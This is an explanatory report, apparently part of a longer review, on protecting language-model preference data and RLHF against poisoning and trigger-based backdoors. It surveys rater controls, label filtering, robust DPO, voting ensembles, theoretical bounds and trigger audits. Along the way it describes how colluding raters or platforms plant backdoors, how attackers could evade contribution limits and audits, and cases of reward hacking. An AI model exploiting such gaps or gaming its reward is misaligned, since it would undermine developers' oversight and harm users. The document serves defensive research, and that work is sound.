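Defences can still make an attack more expensive. Feng and colleagues' harmful RL runs took 1.3 to 1.8 hours on a single data-centre chip. They estimate that turning a pretrained model into a harmful assistant takes 500 to 2,560 chip-hours, hundreds of times as much. That would deter a casual attacker, but the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a budget of millions of dollars, could easily afford it.

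Developers rarely publish tests against even a modest attacker. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most technical reports for leading open-weight models don't mention any attempt to tamper with the model. As of August 2026, gpt-oss was the only model the paper's researchers knew of whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

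## How can feedback and training data be protected?

An honest developer's best protection is probably control over who writes prompts, who rates answers and how much each person contributes. Most of these controls have no known published test against an attacker. Researchers have tested ways to filter or discount false preference labels, but mostly against random errors or with 10% to 40% of labels corrupted. A rater who uses a trigger corrupts far fewer labels and leaves ordinary test scores unchanged.

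### Controls on people and data

| Control | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who supplied each prompt and label, and which tools handled them | Untraceable changes between collection and training | No known test |
| One person writes the prompt, another rates the answers | A rater rewarding harmful answers to their own triggered prompts | Suggested by Rando and Tramèr, not tested |
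| Different prompts for the reward model and for RL | The policy practising on triggered prompts | Not tested directly, but the annotator attack assumes shared prompts |
| A limit on contributions per account | One person supplying enough poison | OpenAI used a limit for InstructGPT, with no test against attackers |
| Testing the reward model before RL | A corrupted reward model reaching the policy | Tested: ordinary accuracy tests miss a trigger |

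Rando and Tramèr mention the second control in a footnote, adding that Anthropic did not explore it because having one person do both jobs gave good results.

A rough calculation suggests that separating prompt writing from rating would be a strong defence. Suppose colluding raters make up a share $f$ of the workforce and the developer assigns prompts to raters at random. The group can put the trigger in every prompt it writes, but its members rate only a share $f$ of those prompts. If honest raters choose the safer answer 90% of the time and colluding raters choose it 10% of the time, the safer answer wins $0.9 - 0.8f$ of the labels on triggered prompts, so it keeps its majority until the group makes up half the workforce. Without this separation, Rando and Tramèr's attack needed about 5% of the data.

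The protection would disappear if raters could choose their tasks, because malicious raters could look for tasks containing the trigger. It also does not protect against a supplier who sells a finished dataset.

Using separate prompts for RL should stop an attack that relies on a rare trigger word. If no RL prompt contains the word, the policy never samples an answer to a triggered prompt, so the corrupted reward model cannot reinforce the attacker's behaviour. Poisoned SFT data could still teach that behaviour, and triggers such as an angry tone or a common opening word would appear in almost any set of prompts.

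A limit on each user's contributions depends on identity checks, because an attacker can otherwise get around it by opening more accounts. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per customer would have let through all 200 hostile ratings in the LLM Hypnosis experiment. With a limit of 20, that attacker would need 10 accounts, and someone who needed 2,130 poisoned comparisons would need 107. Where accounts are free, this would only slightly hinder an attacker.

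Records have to cover the tools as well as the people. Entezami and Naseh describe a malicious platform that swaps labels after the developer has handed over the data, so records made at collection would show that every rater behaved honestly. To detect the swap, the developer would have to compare those records with the labels that the training program read, and could not trust the platform to make the comparison.

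Outsiders can rarely tell which controls a company uses. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned feedback for image generators, follows preference data through five stages of collection and use, but describes an attacker's access to the raters as a premise and "not a verifiable fact".

### Finding labels that look wrong

The token-probability checks used in shared training would not detect manipulation by a rater, because raters only choose between answers that the developer's own model wrote. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't help either. Rando and Tramèr point out that RLHF data is supposed to contain them, because training has to penalise harmful answers. The remaining option is to check the labels.

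In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) train two reward models side by side. For each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it rates most plausible, and the other model trains on that selection. Swapping selections keeps a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. The developer has to estimate the share of bad labels in advance, because this estimate determines how many pairs to drop.

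The method was tested on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over five tests, recalculated from the individual results.

| Labels swapped at random | Ordinary reward model | With mutual filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 68.2% |

Filtering helped even when the researchers swapped no labels, presumably because the public datasets already contain many bad ones. With 40% of the labels swapped, the largest gain was 9.9 points, on RewardBench. On held-out data from the same source as the training pairs, the gain was only 1.1 points.

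Random labeling errors are hard to learn and easy to spot because they contradict the surrounding data. When an attacker swaps the labels on prompts that contain a trigger, the swapped labels are consistent with one another. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models became more confident in their wrong judgments as the poisoning rate rose. A filter that keeps the examples a model learns easily could therefore keep the poisoned pairs, unless it removed them before the model learned the trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

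A reward model that has never been trained on the poisoned data would be better at identifying poisoned labels. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7-billion-parameter model agreed with about 73% of honest labels, so it should agree with only 27% of swapped ones. If 5% of the labels were poisoned and the developer deleted every pair on which the clean model disagreed with the label, this would remove 73% of the poisoned pairs and 27% of the honest ones, reducing the poisoned share to about 1.9%. Their standard attack on the chat model failed at 3%, but 1.9% is still enough to corrupt a reward model.

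To check labels with a model trained on other raters' work, the developer needs records of who labelled what. It could train one model on half the raters' labels and use it to check the other half's, then reverse the roles. A lone saboteur's labels would not influence the model that checks them, but colluders in both halves could still protect each other.

A related defense is to score the raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to labels on which annotators agree. The method requires several people to rate the same pairs. Among raters who agree as often as InstructGPT's contractors did (73%), a saboteur who swapped one label in five would agree with the others about 64% of the time, and roughly 200 shared comparisons would be enough to detect the difference. The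 method would not reveal the saboteur if nobody else rated the triggered prompts.

*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find which features drive a model's preference judgements and which annotations influence them most. A developer could use this method to choose labels for human review.

### Training that discounts suspicious labels

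A developer can limit the damage any label can do instead of deleting labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats bad labels as rare outliers. A penalty in the training objective lets the method account for a few labels that don't fit without changing the reward model to match them. This adds negligible computation. Like mutual filtering, the method targets mistakes that don't fit the pattern, and consistent labels on triggered prompts may not look like outliers.

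Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turned the mathematics of their own attack on DPO into a defence. In their simplified policy, swapping a label gives training a fixed push, so the defender can calculate the size of that push for every pair before training:

$$s_i = \beta\,\big\|\psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)\big\|$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of features that describes an answer and $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength. The score doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, while a softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to identify false labels.

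One study trained on 160,000 pairs, 30% of them with swapped labels, which it describes as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. It measured how far the resulting policy drifted from one trained on clean data, on a scale where 0 means no drift.

| Attack | No trimming | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the pairs with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
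| Steers towards a target policy | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

All three methods in the second row also penalize moving away from the starting policy. The first row is a best case for trimming, because the attack swaps exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. Trimming reduced the drift by only 9.3% against the targeted attack.

The defender must also guess an upper limit on the number of swapped labels. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defense discards honest data. Yang and colleagues found that, at smaller attack sizes, losing this data could do more harm than the attack. That is a serious drawback because real backdoors may need only 0.5% to 5% of the labels. The proof covers only policies that are linear in fixed features. For other policies, the researchers report only preliminary tests on small networks.

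*TPO* (2026), a variant of DPO that trains for the worst case within a range of possible datasets, has a similar mismatch. Its evaluation used poisoning rates of 10% to 40% and measured average accuracy on clean test pairs. This reasonably tests whether a model can learn despite many false labels, but a backdoor would not lower the score.

An attacker can also manipulate training by adding answers to the data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-duplicates of an answer can shift the rewards that standard RLHF learns, even if every label is honest. Its remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

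### Ensembles help when their members see different data

Averaging several reward models gives only partial protection because the models can share a weakness. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles whose members were pretrained separately resist over-optimisation better than those whose members differ only in fine-tuning, but even the more diverse ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking.

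In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged each answer to a mathematics problem, and the reward was the average of their judgements. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

Both results concern flaws that a model finds by itself. If the labels are poisoned, ensemble members trained on the same dataset would all learn the same trigger, so splitting the data between them should help more than adding members.

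Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tested a split of this kind. They divided Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts, trained a separate model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on every token of the answer. Even if one corrupted example gives an attacker full control of a model's vote, $k$ corrupted examples can't change the winning token as long as

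$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the two leading tokens. If 15 models vote for one token and five for another, no four examples can change the result.

Such guarantees cover far fewer corrupted examples than real attacks use. With 20 models, even a unanimous vote protects against only nine corrupted examples, while Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212. Against nine corrupted examples, simple voting guaranteed the first token on 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off vote raised this range to 42–62%.

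The models did much better in practice than guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to steer answers towards chosen subjects. The worst attack success rate for a single model was 48.9%, which voting cut to 5.7%. Success was below 6% in every test with voting. The guarantee can't explain this, because every part of the data contained poison. One possible reason is that each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Another is that a behaviour that appears in a minority of models is outvoted.

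Running 20 models for every answer takes a lot of computation. In a related SFT experiment with 500 models, an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3 seconds, although running the models in parallel on enough GPUs could remove the delay. Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

Splitting the data by contributor could make the method better at protecting against a dishonest rater. If each rater's labels went to only one model, a dishonest rater could control only one vote no matter how many labels they swapped, and $k$ in the formula would count dishonest raters instead of examples. Voting among reward models would also take less computation than voting among chat models, since reward models run only during training. Neither variation has a known test.

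### What the theory guarantees

Theorists study how much performance a learner must lose when an attacker corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the feedback. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees limiting this loss for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. The guarantees hold against an attacker who reads the whole dataset, then changes labels, answers or both.

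Their method first looks for the reward function that best explains the most consistent $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, ignoring the rest. It then collects all the reward functions that fit almost as well, and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. One of their bounds is

$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; O\big(\nu\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2 d^{3/2}\big)$$

The left side is the average reward lost by using the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ instead of the best policy. On the right, $H$ is the number of steps in a task, $d$ is the number of features that describe each step, and $\nu$ measures how poorly the data covers the situations that the best policy would meet. The $O$ omits constant factors. With enough data, the loss is at most proportional to the square root of the corrupted share of the data.

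The bound grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$ if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, and with the fourth root of $\varepsilon$ under a weaker coverage condition. The table shows only the part of each bound that depends on $\varepsilon$. The other factors differ, so the entries are comparable within a column but not across columns.

| Corrupted share | Full coverage, about $\varepsilon$ | Bound above, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Weaker condition, $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
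|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Reducing corruption from 5% to 0.5% of the data shrinks the first bound tenfold, the second about threefold and the third by less than half. When coverage is poor, removing most of the poisoned data improves the guarantee much less.

Later work extends the theory to other settings. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) obtained the same near-linear and square-root rates for several agents that affect one another. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) studied a learner that keeps collecting feedback, one comparison per round. Their bound on the total loss has one term for ordinary uncertainty and another proportional to the number of false labels.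 The effect of false labels per round shrinks towards zero as feedback accumulates if their number stays fixed, but not if an attacker always supplies the same share of the labels.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Mandal and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of known, fixed features. Rando and Tramèr's reward models partly fit this assumption because they end in a linear layer, but the features feeding that layer change during training, and a poisoned model can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Nika and colleagues say they know of no robust estimation method that would extend this analysis much beyond linear rewards.

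The bound would also be useless at the scale of a language model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model feeds 4,096 features into its last layer. If an answer is treated as a single step, and $\nu$ and the hidden constants are set to 1, the paper's limits on the size of rewards mean that no policy can lose more than 128. The bound is then below 128 only if fewer than one label in four million is false, so a single false label in a dataset of 42,500 comparisons makes it uninformative.

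Coverage is a deeper problem, because honest raters don't use the trigger and their data therefore contains no information about what the model should do when it appears. The guarantee also concerns average reward, and a backdoor that responds only to the attacker's prompts barely changes the average. A model could therefore satisfy the bound and still have a backdoor.

This also helps reconcile two results that appear to conflict. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the theory by Nika and colleagues, an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Yet Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents planted a backdoor in pretraining, regardless of the amount of clean text. The theory concerns an attacker who wants to change the whole policy, which honest data counteracts. Honest data doesn't counteract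 a backdoor in the same way, because the backdoor acts only when its trigger is present. Collecting more honest feedback is therefore a much better defence against general sabotage than against a backdoor.

The learner must also know $\varepsilon$ or an upper limit on it. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world and left language models to future work. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which certifies learning against an attacker who adapts during training, comes a little closer to the language-model setting. Its experiment uses real ratings of chatbot answers, but the reward model is a linear function of features from an older language model.

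### Why clean benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures average behaviour on the prompts it contains. After 10% poisoning, for example, Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model was right on about 74% of ordinary pairs but only 27% of triggered ones.

If 1% of the test prompts happened to contain the trigger, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.5 points. On a test of 2,200 pairs, chance alone moves the score by about 0.9 points. A larger benchmark would measure the average more precisely, but it would not help if none of its prompts contained the trigger.

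### What an audit for unknown triggers can find

Unlike an outside auditor, the developer can search the training data, where any trigger planted through feedback must appear. The developer could list every word that occurs in, say, 100 or more prompts and check how often a clean reward model agrees with the labels on those prompts. For a word on 212 poisoned prompts, the clean model would agree with about 57 labels, compared with about 155, give or take six or seven, for an ordinary word on as many prompts. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, even after checking tens of thousands of words.

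The calculation depends on Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures, and no published test of such an audit is known. The audit would fail if the attacker varied the wording, as the attack with angry phrases does, unless the developer also grouped prompts by tone or subject. It would also wrongly flag topics on which honest raters disagree with the clean model, so people would have to review what it flagged.

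Without the data, an auditor has to search the model for triggers. One of Rando and Tramèr's triggers was a single token, and Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Adding each in turn to 20 test pairs would take about 1.3 million scorings, which is feasible. Two-token triggers have about a billion possible combinations, which is too many to try in practice.

Many triggers are not fixed strings. Zhou and colleagues describe triggers based on sentence structure, writing style, punctuation or a sequence of harmful questions over several turns. In their table of attacks, they list detection methods for some of these but no known defence for several others. For one attack that edits a model's weights directly, they report that both detection and removal were ineffective or didn't apply.

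Developers can instead try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, but CleanGen and CROW, the two defences tested on RLVR, left most of the backdoor in place. If an audit finds a trigger, the developer can trace and remove it, but an audit that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of trigger it searched for.
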